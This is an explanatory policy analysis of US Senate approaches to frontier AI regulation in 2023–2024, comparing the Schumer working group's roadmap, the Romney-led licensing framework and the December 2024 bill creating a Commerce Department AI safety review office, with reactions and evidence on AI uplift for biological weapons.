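The senators were firmer about how people use AI than about which models companies release. In the chapter on high-impact uses, they wrote that the government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of AI systems it buys. They suggested case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses where existing law fell short. They also asked committees to consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior, and to review whether other uses should be "either extremely limited or banned".

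### Artificial general intelligence, export controls and classification

The roadmap's most drastic ideas are in the chapter on national security, where a reader looking for AI regulation might not think to check.

The roadmap addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The senators noted that experts did not agree on how to define AGI or how to tell whether a system had reached it. They asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and develop a policy framework from that analysis. They also wanted Congress to strengthen the intelligence agencies' monitoring of AI, including AGI, that adversaries develop.

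Romney's group had left this subject out. MIRI complained that the framework covered only human misuse, a criticism that does not apply to the roadmap in the same way. The working group mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" on the roadmap's second page and asked for an assessment of the risks of AGI. However, it asked only for study, while the framework imposed duties to address its narrower list of dangers.

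On hardware, the working group asked committees to ensure that the Bureau of Industry and Security managed critical technologies proactively, and to examine whether the bureau needed new powers. It also wanted them to examine whether chipmakers could feasibly build security mechanisms into high-end AI chips, which might, for instance, reveal a chip's location or limit what it can do. The working group did not mention the framework's know-your-customer rules for hardware sellers.

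The senators also raised the possibility of export controls on AI systems themselves. These controls are a form of licensing, since a company generally needs a license from the bureau to send a controlled item abroad. They would not stop a company from selling the same model at home.

The working group asked for a way to determine when an AI system, if acquired by an adversary, would pose "such a grave risk to national security" that it should be considered classified. It suggested as an example the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers information about the design of nuclear weapons. The law treats such information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document.

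A company whose model fell into such a category could not publish the weights or offer the model to ordinary customers. Under the framework, even a higher-risk model might have received a license for limited public use. Schumer's group therefore raised the strictest control in either text, although it asked only for criteria and did not recommend classifying anything.

### The wording of the requests

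A search of the roadmap's 31 pages, including the list of participants and the forum summaries, found no form of the word "license". The roadmap also does not mention the framework or its four sponsors.

In the chapter on risk, the senators wrote "encourages" five times and never wrote "must". Most of the chapter's requests are for committees to consider, explore, investigate or support something. Such wording is not unusual when senators advise committees they do not control, and a chairman who ignored the requests would face no consequence.

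But the roadmap's wording varies in strength. On AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the working group asked committees to "develop legislation". It said that it "supports" a strong federal privacy law and listed what the law should address. It also named six pending bills, on subjects from shared research computing to small-business loans, but none in the chapter on risk. The roadmap was therefore more tentative about frontier models than about these other subjects, and the usual politeness between senators does not fully explain the difference.

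### The framework and the roadmap compared

| | Framework, April 16, 2024 | Roadmap, May 15, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | AI of every kind; for rules on risk, a preference for capabilities, with proxy metrics in the interim |
| Risks | Help in making biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AGI, job losses, bias, privacy, elections, copyright, harm to children and others |
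| Duties | Developers give notice, build in safeguards and secure their models; hardware sellers report large sales and vet customers | No new duties; companies encouraged to test their systems |
| Gate before release | Evaluation and a license | Companies encouraged to hold back systems that fail industry standards; committees to work out when to require evaluation |
| Agency | One oversight entity, with four candidates | No regulator; more money for existing agencies |
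| Money | None requested | At least $32 billion a year for civilian AI, plus defense spending |
| Legal force | None; an outline for a law | None; advice to committees |

The working group had received the framework a month earlier, but its May roadmap left out every binding part of it. The senators gave no argument against any of those parts and said that their list was incomplete, so "declined" describes what they did better than "rejected".

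The working group left open whether the government should be able to stop a model's release. A committee could have answered the request on pre-deployment evaluation by proposing the license that Romney's group wanted, or only a requirement to run tests and keep the results. The working group also asked for criteria on open-weight models, export controls and classification, and left the decisions to others.

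Although the roadmap did not propose a license, the two groups agreed on several other points. Both thought developers should test powerful models before releasing them and expected the rules to change as the technology did. They looked to the same parts of the government for expertise, chiefly NIST, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Energy Department. Both wanted the United States to keep its lead over foreign rivals.

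The working group also shared the Romney group's concern about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which the senators had asked it to include in any comprehensive plan. The framework's other extreme risk was cyberattacks, but the working group wrote about AI mainly as a way to strengthen American cyber capabilities and did not single out AI-assisted hacking as a danger for committees to address.

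## The December 2024 bill: a power to prohibit instead of a license

In December 2024, seven months after the roadmap, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Hassan, returned to the question the working group had left open. Their bill would have let the government stop the release of a dangerous frontier model. The senators no longer proposed that developers get permission first, so officials would have had to act in time to prevent a release.

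In Senator Maggie Hassan's press release, Romney said the group had spent months "turning our framework into bipartisan legislation", and Moran mentioned feedback from the tech industry and the government. Neither explained why the bill dropped the license. According to the release, the bill includes "a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment", so some of the feedback was probably about delay. Politics had also changed, as Trump had won the presidency six weeks earlier, and Romney offered the bill to "the incoming administration" as a "starting point for discussion".

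### An office in the Commerce Department

The senators picked the Commerce Department from the framework's four candidates for the oversight entity. The department would have had 180 days after the bill became law to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The office would be run by an under secretary with national security experience, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

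The senators also kept some features of their first candidate, the interagency committee. The office would coordinate with eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, and each would lend it at least one employee for a year or more. Hassan's press release compared the office's evaluations to the reviews of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, attributed the comparison to the bill, but the bill does not mention the Committee on Foreign Investment.

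Writing the new powers into law would have met part of Nicholas Reese's objection to Commerce, though the department would still have had to learn how to use them. The under secretary could appoint up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on recruitment and pay. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, described these as "a team of 50 technical experts", but 50 was the limit on special appointments, not the size of the staff.

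The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The senators did not say how many years the sum should last. The roadmap's target for civilian AI spending was $32 billion a year, 640 times as much.

### From the test to the decision

The office would have had a year from enactment to design an evaluation and write the regulations for it. The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test". A developer that wanted to release a covered model would run the test itself, then send the office a written notice with the results.

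This settled a question that the framework had left open, in the developers' favor. MIRI had warned in May against letting companies evaluate themselves. Under the bill, the office would at least decide what the tests covered and how to judge the results, and it could demand any additional materials it needed for a review. Those materials might have included access to the model, but the bill did not give officials an explicit right to test a model themselves. Officials would have had trouble telling whether a reassuring report reflected a safe model or careless testing.

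After receiving the notice, the under secretary could choose whether to open a review. In a review, officials would assess the results, decide whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" the danger, and check that it had followed the rest of the law. The under secretary could then prohibit the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security.

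That was the only ground for a prohibition. A developer with a safe model and poor cybersecurity could break the law and be fined, but the under secretary could not block the release for that reason. Anyone who received a prohibition would also receive an explanation.

### Risk against a baseline

The framework's test was whether a model had enough safeguards. The bill kept that test and also required the evaluation to assess whether a model could produce outputs that raised the five risks above a baseline. The under secretary would set the baseline by measuring how well a person could create such a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

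This puts the idea of uplift into statutory language, so a model that only repeats what is already online does not raise the risk above the baseline.

In a hypothetical test, officials give 100 biology students a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Ten students succeed with the internet alone, 30 succeed with the model when its safeguards are off, and 12 succeed with the model when its safeguards are on. The model can clearly raise the risk, and its safeguards remove most of the increase. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining increase of two students matters. The senators left that decision to the under secretary and did not say how large an increase was too large.

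They also did not say who the "person" was. A model that explains basic technique might help a student a great deal and a trained virologist not at all, while one that solves an obscure technical problem might help only the virologist. The office would probably have needed separate baselines for people of different skill levels and for each of the five risks.

Under the phrase about access, people in the comparison group cannot use a covered model, but they can use any smaller one, including a capable chatbot trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. As smaller models improve, this baseline rises, and a new frontier model looks less dangerous by comparison even if it is just as useful to a terrorist.

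The definition's baseline is strict because it excludes all covered models. A developer could not defend a dangerous model by showing that a rival's covered model already gave the same help. If the baseline had been the best model on the market, developers could have increased the danger in small steps, none large enough to justify a prohibition.

### Could a developer release a model during the review?

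The U.S. Senate text does not require developers to give the office 90 days to review a model, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that they would have to provide "a 90-day window." The sponsors' summary and the press coverage give the impression that a developer would wait for an answer.

The bill's only ban on release is in section 9, which bars anyone from deploying a covered model "that has been prohibited from deployment". Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model must run the evaluation, notify the office and submit the results. None of the bill's ten sections forbids release while a review is pending, so the bill, read literally, would have let a developer publish a model the day after sending its notice.

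The senators may have meant developers to wait for the review before release. They headed the relevant subsection "Pre-Deployment Review" and gave officials a 90-day deadline, which would be odd if developers did not have to wait. A court might have inferred a waiting period from this. But the bill included a prison term, and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly, so a developer that released early would have had the better argument.

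The phrase "presumption of approval" also does not appear in the bill's text. It describes the bill's effect fairly but is a little misleading, because the bill did not require approval. If the under secretary ignored a notice, the developer could release the model.

A regulation could have closed most of the gap. Section 8 would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines for its requirements, including the evaluation and the notice. The Secretary could, for example, have required notice at least 95 days before release, long enough for a full review and a decision. A developer that released its model 30 days after giving notice would then have broken the regulation and risked fines, perhaps $65 million if officials charged the maximum for each of the remaining 65 days. It would not have risked prison, which the bill reserved for releasing a prohibited model.

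Even with that regulation, the bill would not have created a license, since silence from the Secretary after day 95 would have left the developer free to go ahead. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" set timelines, so a real check before release would have depended on a rule the Secretary could have declined to write.

The power to prohibit was weakest for open-weight releases. If a company had published the weights on day 1, a prohibition on day 90 would have come too late, and the company would have broken no law by publishing. A late prohibition would still work against a model that a company ran on its own servers, because the bill's definition of deployment includes providing access and the company would have to switch the service off.

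The office's power to prohibit would also have expired, because a prohibition had to follow a review and officials had to finish the review within 90 days of accepting the notice. If an outside researcher found 200 days after that acceptance that a simple trick defeated a model's safeguards, the under secretary would have had no clear way to act.

### A calendar for one refused model

Suppose the Secretary has written the 95-day rule and a developer obeys it. Officials use all the time the bill allows and then refuse the release. The developer asks for a second review the day it hears, is refused again, and appeals to the Secretary.

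| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The developer runs the evaluation and sends notice with the results |
| 0 | The under secretary accepts the notice, which starts the clock |
| 90 | Last day for officials to finish the review |
| 95 | Last day for the under secretary to notify the developer of a prohibition; the developer requests a second review |
| 185 | Last day for officials to finish the second review |
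| 190 | Last day for the under secretary to notify the developer of the second result; the developer appeals to the Secretary |
| 280 | Last day for the Secretary to confirm or change the decision |

The developer could instead appeal on day 95 and receive the Secretary's answer by about day 185. The bill would not have barred the developer from requesting a second review at the same time.

Day 0 of the first period would have been the day the under secretary accepted the notice, not the day the developer sent it. The bill set no deadline for acceptance, so an overworked office could have gained weeks by returning notices as incomplete. The second period would have started when the office received the request, and the under secretary would have had to open that review and give it priority.

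A developer would also need time to fix its model. If it spent 30 days improving the safeguards before asking again, the second answer could arrive as late as day 220. The explanation given with the refusal would help the developer make the fixes, and the under secretary could add technical advice.

The deadlines bound the government more tightly than the developer. The under secretary could prohibit a release only by notifying the developer within five days of the end of the review. If the office missed that deadline, it would lose its chance to block the model, however dangerous its reviewers thought the model was.

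### Prison and fines

The framework had no penalties, but under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Anyone who failed to comply with the law or its regulations, including chip sellers and data center owners, could be fined up to $1 million a day. Only the prison term depended on what the person knew, although the Center for AI Policy described the fines as applying to known violations.

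The attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the law. A court order might have stopped a developer that skipped the evaluation. It would have been much harder to get one against a developer that submitted its results and released the model without waiting, since that developer had arguably done all the bill required.

### What the senators dropped, narrowed and added

| | Framework, April 2024 | December bill |
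|---|---|---|
| Release | Unlawful without a license | Lawful unless the under secretary prohibits it |
| Conditions on release | Tiers, from open weights to vetted customers | None; the model is either prohibited or not |
| Before training | Notice to the oversight entity | No notice |
| Reports on safeguards and security | Optional | Required |
| Hardware | Sellers and renters report large purchases or use | Data center owners report location and owner |
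| Customer checks | All customers, especially foreign ones | Foreign customers only |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Penalties, deadlines, appeals | None | All three |

The bill had no tiers and gave the under secretary no way to attach conditions, so refusals would have been less flexible. A developer could not have released a prohibited biology model to anyone outside the company, not even to vetted drug companies. In practice, the two sides might have bargained, with the developer offering not to release the weights openly and to submit a narrower plan, but the bill did not set out such a bargain or make it enforceable.

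Because the bill no longer required notice before training, officials might have learned late that a frontier model existed. Developers would still have had to follow the office's standards for red-teaming during training and report on their compliance, which could have revealed a training run. Data center owners would have had to report only the building's location and owner. But this requirement would have covered companies that made their own chips, which the framework's duty on sellers might have missed.

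The bill narrowed the customer checks to foreign customers, and it counted any company organized under American law as a United States person, whoever owned it. A foreign government could have set up a company in Delaware and rented computing power through it, and the cloud provider would have had no duty under the bill to ask who was behind it. Sellers would have had to collect information about a customer's real owners only when the customer was itself foreign.

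The bill was also less clear than the framework about models that a company never released. The framework would have required notice, safeguards and security for them, though no evaluation. The bill defined a covered model partly as one "accessible to users in the United States". A model that only its developer's engineers can use may not fit that definition, and the company would then have had no duty under the bill even to protect the weights from theft. Read literally, the definition would leave almost nothing to review, since no model is accessible to the public before its release. The sponsors can't have meant that, and probably wanted to cover foreign models offered to Americans and leave out models sold only abroad.

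The bill reached further than the framework in one respect, perhaps by accident, because it treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer. A graduate student who downloaded an open-weight frontier model, trained it further on legal documents and posted the result would have had to run the government's evaluation and send notice, or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. This is hard to reconcile with the senators' statement in the bill that new requirements should not keep out new entrants.

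The only new danger on the list was radiological weapons, which Biden's executive order had already included. These weapons, such as "dirty bombs", scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they are far easier to build than nuclear bombs and far less destructive.

At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would also recommend to Congress any changes to the 10^26 threshold, based on what models could do. This was close to the roadmap's preference for rules based on capabilities. But only Congress could change the threshold, so it might still have gone out of date.

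### Responses and the end of the bill

The advocacy groups that had wanted a law on extreme risks were pleased. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, said the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", and praised the presumption of approval, the 90-day deadline and the penalties. His claim about innovation is plausible for the large developers, since few companies would cross the threshold and those that did could plan around a fixed deadline. His claim about security is more doubtful, because the presumption that eased the burden on developers would also allow the release of dangerous models unless an official intervened in time.

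Brad Carson of ARI called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". The group's announcement described it as a defense against the misuse and misalignment of AI, misalignment being when systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The bill does address misuse, but it doesn't address misalignment because, like the framework, it leaves out loss of control.

With fifteen days left in the Congress, opponents had little reason to campaign against the bill, and its supporters did not expect it to pass. The day after its introduction, Green-Lowe said it had come too late for that Congress and offered it as a blueprint for 2025. The Commerce Committee did not act on it, and it lapsed on January 3, 2025. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate the same day.

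## Whether the Senate retreated from licensing: the public record of 2023 and 2024

Several senators called for AI licenses in 2023, and Romney's group gave up its own licensing proposal in its December 2024 bill. But people who say the Senate retreated from licensing usually mean the May 2024 roadmap, and the four senators who wrote it were not among those who had called for licenses. They declined other senators' proposals rather than abandoning their own. The only evidence that any of the four ever backed a license is one news report, which does not match the bill that followed. It is harder to judge whether the Senate as a whole lost interest, because it never voted on licensing.

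### Altman's request and the senators' replies

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley. He suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). The requirements would have applied to developing such models as well as releasing them, so his suggestion went further than what Romney's group proposed a year later.

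Lindsey Graham took up the idea most eagerly. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he wanted an agency that could give AI companies licenses and take them away. Altman agreed, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, "absolutely" agreed that there should be an agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself, though when Graham pressed her she said some tools might "potentially" need a license.

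Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He hoped Congress would create an AI agency but doubted it could act quickly or with enough expertise, and he noted that an American agency would have no power over developers abroad. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

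A senator can support a new agency without supporting licensing. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, punishes companies for deceiving customers but does not license them. In Axios' *Bennet pitches his AI agency* (2023), Senator Michael Bennet named the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Communications Commission, which both grant permissions, as models for a new agency. But he described an agency that would work out rules gradually, much as courts do, and he acknowledged "some trepidation" among Republicans.

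On the day of Altman's testimony, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, called a national regulator with licensing powers "seriously flawed". In the center's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023), she argued that regulators need to know the industry they oversee and that harm in consumer finance looks quite different from harm elsewhere.

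### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their own framework on September 8, 2023. The text from Sen. Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to run programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

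These conditions concern how a company operates, so a developer could presumably have released several models under one license. The plan was also much broader than the Romney group's. Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of a model it would cover, while Romney's group exempted every existing model.

Witnesses at a hearing on the plan that month, including Microsoft president Brad Smith and NVIDIA chief scientist Bill Dally, generally thought it a good start, according to Kramer Levin's *US Senate Holds Hearing on Bipartisan AI Framework*. Two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, went further in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), asking for a similar license in tiers, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

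Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. In June 2024, Roll Call still listed the plan among several proposals that Congress had not fast-tracked.

By April 2024, at least eight senators had publicly asked for some kind of AI license: four Republicans (Graham, Hawley, Romney and Moran), three Democrats (Warren, Blumenthal and Reed) and one independent (King). Durbin, Booker, Welch and Bennet wanted an agency. Other senators may have agreed without saying so, but these twelve were a small minority of the Senate, and none belonged to the working group.

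### What Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young had said

Schumer's earliest proposal was his toughest. In April 2023, a month before Altman testified, he announced a plan to require companies to let independent experts test AI technologies before "a public release or update" and to give users the results. He expected the results to inform both users and the government. Senate Democrats' announcement, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention any power to stop a release, so the plan was closer to an audit with disclosure than to a license.

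Schumer set out his approach at length in a June 21 speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, but he did not repeat the testing requirement. He called for "guardrails" on how companies develop, audit and deploy AI, and for systems that can explain their answers in simple terms (CSIS, 2023). He described innovation as the "North Star" and did not propose a license or an agency.

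Schumer did soften his position, but on mandatory testing rather than licensing. In April 2023 he wanted to require independent testing of AI before release. He had stopped stressing that requirement ten months before Romney's letter arrived, and in May 2024 he joined three colleagues in asking committees when it might be warranted.

Schumer was at least willing to hear the case for licenses. Licensing was on the agenda for the afternoon session of the first AI Insight Forum in September 2023, according to Axios (2023). Schumer told Axios afterward that there had been support in the room for a new agency, but he did not endorse one himself.

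The day before that forum, Leigh Ann Caldwell of The Washington Post asked Rounds and Heinrich whether they supported Blumenthal and Hawley's proposals, including a single AI regulator and mandatory licenses. The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* (2023) reported that both said they would consider the ideas but leave the direction of legislation to the committees. Rounds called the framework "an interesting concept" and said that committees knew the industries they already regulated. Heinrich largely agreed, and wanted to combine the committees' work and then fill any gaps.

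Neither senator opposed licensing, but Rounds's approach leads naturally to a separate regulator for each industry, and a single licensing body would be hard to fit into that system. In late February 2024, seven weeks before Romney's group sent its framework, Rounds described the coming roadmap as "very general guidelines". He added, in Axios' *Rounds on what's next for AI policy* (2024), that the working group was "not so much telling everybody what to do". The roadmap would probably have contained few firm proposals of any kind even if Romney's group had never sent its framework.

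Young was the most skeptical of the four. In August 2023 he said he did not expect sweeping AI legislation and thought that many existing laws "merely need to be applied", according to Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023). After the forums ended, he spoke at an event with Martin Casado, a venture capitalist who had taken part in the eighth. According to the transcript published by Casado's firm, a16z, Young said that his colleagues had come to accept regulation with "a light touch approach". He thought the forums had helped to "keep certain colleagues honest", meaning those who might have moved aggressively to regulate. He also preferred laws that forbid harmful conduct without naming a technology, except in rare cases, and a license for frontier models would have had to be one of those exceptions.

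But on April 18, 2024, two days after Romney's letter, IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024) relayed a Politico story that Young and Maria Cantwell planned to introduce a bill to license advanced AI systems. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee, so a licensing bill from her would have mattered a great deal.

The two senators introduced their bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, the same day with John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, according to MeriTalk's *Senate AI Action Targets Risks, Private Sector Help*. Its main purpose was to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The bill stressed that the institute's standards should stay voluntary, according to the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2024). An earlier draft may have included a licensing requirement, but given Young's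 other remarks, it seems more likely that Politico, or the summary of its story, got the bill wrong.

### Whether the Senate as a whole cooled on licensing

The claim that the Senate had retreated from licensing appeared within days of the roadmap's release. In *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed a "shift away from preemptive regulation" and observed that mandatory licensing had dominated some earlier discussions. It did dominate the May 2023 hearing, but a different group of senators held that hearing.

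The bills that senators were writing are better evidence. R Street, which also opposes licensing, looked at three broad Senate bills in the spring of 2024 and found no licensing scheme in any of them. The strictest, from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, would have made developers of the most critical AI systems certify, under threat of fines, that they met federal standards. The others were Cantwell and Young's bill and a modest one on technical standards from Mark Warner and Blackburn.

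None of these sponsors was among the eight senators who had asked for licenses, so their bills show that alternatives to licensing had found supporters, not that supporters of licensing had changed their minds. Romney's group had doubled the number of senators publicly asking for a license, from four to eight, when it published its framework. In December, the group replaced the license with a power to prohibit, the clearest case of senators backing away from a license they had proposed.

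The bills that made progress that summer would have required even less. Committees had sent ten AI bills to the full Senate by the time Rounds announced five more in September 2024. Mintz's *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024) judged that all but one of the fifteen put off a substantive response to AI, and concluded that lawmakers could agree on studies, awareness campaigns and agency activity.

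In September 2023, when interest in licensing was perhaps at its highest, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that the Republican speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, opposed a new agency to regulate AI. Any licensing law would have needed the House's approval, so the idea had poor prospects even before any senators lost interest in it.

### Reactions to the roadmap

Business groups were mostly pleased with the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended it and offered to help carry it out. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, noted what it left out, including "calls for a one-size-fits-all federal agency". Omaar, who had attacked the licensing proposal a year earlier, said the roadmap would help the United States avoid Europe's mistakes.

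Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2024) praised the roadmap's proposals on research funding, the semiconductor program and visas for skilled workers. The Chamber's two reservations were that the roadmap lacked a coherent international strategy and a way for the government to hire enough experts. Richards did not mention licensing or testing before release.

Civil society groups were mostly hostile to the roadmap, and several published a "shadow report" in response. They complained mainly about the harm AI was already doing. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union cited tenant-screening software, whose errors harm Black and Latino applicants most. Others objected to the closed meetings, the defense spending and the $32 billion, which they feared would enrich the largest companies.

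Few of them asked for anything like the Romney group's license, which would not have covered tenant screening. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, came closest. Its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, wanted to require companies to show that products were safe before releasing them, and they called the forums "a stalling tactic". Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, repeated its long-standing call for an expert digital regulator.

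Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said the roadmap read as if "Sam Altman and Big Tech lobbyists" had written it. This was unfair to Altman in one respect, because he had publicly asked the Senate for a licensing agency and the roadmap did not include one.

Free-market critics found the roadmap vague but preferred it to the alternatives. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024) called it "full of aspirations and empty of much actual content", but expressed relief that the senators had not followed the European Union in calling for government safety checks before release. Matt Mittelsteadt of George Mason University's Mercatus Center was one of the few to notice the roadmap's more drastic ideas. He objected to new export controls on AI and to secrecy rules modeled on those for nuclear weapons.

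The most constructive response came on June 17 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. Its *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) proposed ways to carry out the roadmap. The working group had preferred rules based on capabilities, and the institute argued that such a system should include testing, auditing and "licensure" for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers would have to prove that a model was fit for release.

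The institute also tried to solve the problem of relying on computing power alone. A model would need independent auditing and a license if it passed any one of several thresholds:

- 10^25 operations in training
- 100 billion parameters
- 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data
- a set score on a test of capabilities or risk

The institute thought that thresholds at about this level would cover fewer than ten existing systems. It suggested starting the new authority inside the Commerce or Energy Department, two of the four candidates on the Romney group's list. The institute advocated licensing and was able to build on the roadmap, which supports the view that the working group had left the question open. But it worried that handing the question to the committees would delay any law until it was too late.

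Romney did not accuse the working group of retreating. In June 2024 he told Roll Call that the United States had taken no regulatory action against the gravest risks and that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year. He said "we move as slow as molasses," particularly in an election year.

### Why the roadmap had no license

The working group included only proposals on which it found agreement, and the forums produced agreement on general points. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, as he recounted in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. OpenAI and IBM, however, had publicly disagreed about licensing since May 2023.

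The rule explains a lot, because a single firm objection could keep a proposal out, but it doesn't show who objected. Young seems the most likely of the four. However, late in 2023 he told The Hill that he had found less disagreement about the government's role than he expected, and that he expected disagreement to grow once the committees took over and the television cameras came on.

Rounds and Heinrich cited committee jurisdiction when Caldwell asked them about licenses eight months before the roadmap, so they did not invent this reason later to excuse an omission. Schumer had also said in June 2023 that committees would remain the "key drivers" of AI policy, though he still hoped for comprehensive legislation. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by January 2024 the plan had shrunk and the committees were taking charge.

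But the working group made specific requests on other subjects despite its respect for the committees. It named a dollar figure for the appropriators and endorsed a federal privacy law, and it could likewise have asked the Commerce Committee to consider a license. Jurisdiction explains why the four senators did not draft a licensing bill, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they did not mention the idea.

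Chris Padilla of IBM told Roll Call that his colleague Montgomery, who had partly accepted licenses for some tools in May 2023, said at one of Schumer's briefings that the country did not need a licensing regime. IBM preferred to make developers and users liable in court for the harm they caused. The company and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress in 2023, and in the weeks after the roadmap it brought as many as 100 executives to Washington to talk to lawmakers about AI.

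The $5.6 million covered every issue IBM lobbied on. Federal disclosure forms list the subjects but give only a total amount, so they don't show how much IBM spent on AI, let alone against licensing. Companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI had asked for licenses, and Microsoft's president had praised the Blumenthal–Hawley plan. Companies may have taken different positions in private, but the public record does not show that they did. It does show that IBM, which opposed licensing, made its case to the people writing the roadmap and liked the result.

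Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely has much less reason to license frontier models. Casado asked Young how likely such a catastrophe was, a question Young had asked him at the forum. Young answered, "Low, but not non-existent." He wanted to hedge against such dangers but to study them properly before taking "more costly action". The roadmap takes a similar approach to artificial general intelligence.

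The other three were less plainly doubtful. After the first forum, Schumer said the government should guard against "doomsday scenarios." Roll Call reported that the roadmap and its supporting material mentioned existential risks only once, but that count left out the doomsday scenarios that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed among its reasons for forming. Senators who thought the danger imaginary would hardly have raised the possibility of classifying AI models like nuclear secrets. Doubt probably affected how soon the senators thought binding rules were needed, at least in Young's case.

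The consensus rule and the deference to committees are the best-supported explanations, but most of the evidence for them comes from the senators' own accounts. Both also let senators politely avoid taking a position, and either could have hidden a private objection to licensing or a company's influence.

This is difficult to settle because the meetings were closed. The working group published no transcript of the debates, and the four offices wrote the roadmap in private. Schumer told the Senate that bipartisanship meant compromise but did not say what each side had given up. He may have wanted a firmer rule on testing and traded it for the Republicans' support on the $32 billion, or he may have lost interest in such a rule long before. The four senators have not said whether they discussed the Romney group's framework.

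## The experiments and measurements behind the proposal

Romney's group argued for a license by saying that advanced models would help people make weapons, and it assumed that the number of operations used in training would identify the models to worry about. Experiments since then show that AI helps novices a great deal with written biology problems and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. The assumption about training operations now looks weaker than the claim about weapons, because companies build some leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

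### The evidence in the senators' letter

The senators wrote that certain current models could produce output that might help someone develop a biological weapon. They cited RAND, Gryphon Scientific, and a group of researchers from universities including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The MIT source was a classroom exercise in which Emily Soice and colleagues asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) reported that the chatbots provided a good deal of relevant information within an hour. The exercise showed that chatbots would answer such questions, but because no second group tried the task with only a search engine, it could not measure how much they helped beyond what a search engine could provide.

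The Gryphon source, Rocco Casagrande's statement to the eighth forum, was an expert's testimony, not a published experiment with a comparison group.

The letter's most vivid example, which the senators called "alarming", was an article by Matt Korda, who had gotten a chatbot to give him instructions for a dirty bomb. Korda noted that the chatbot's first answers contained information broadly available online. The framework's four extreme risks did not include radiological weapons.

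The senators' RAND citation was out of date. They cited an interim report from 2023, whose summary is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. The researchers had found that AI could generate concerning text and left its effect on real operations to future research. RAND's *Policy Currents* (2024), a newsletter, announced the final results on January 25, 2024, 82 days before the senators sent their letter. The endnote lists December 18, 2023, as the last visit to the interim report, while most of the letter's other web citations date from 2024. Citing the interim report was probably an oversight, since the senators described its findings accurately. But the final report included a comparison with people who had no AI, which their other evidence on biological weapons lacked.

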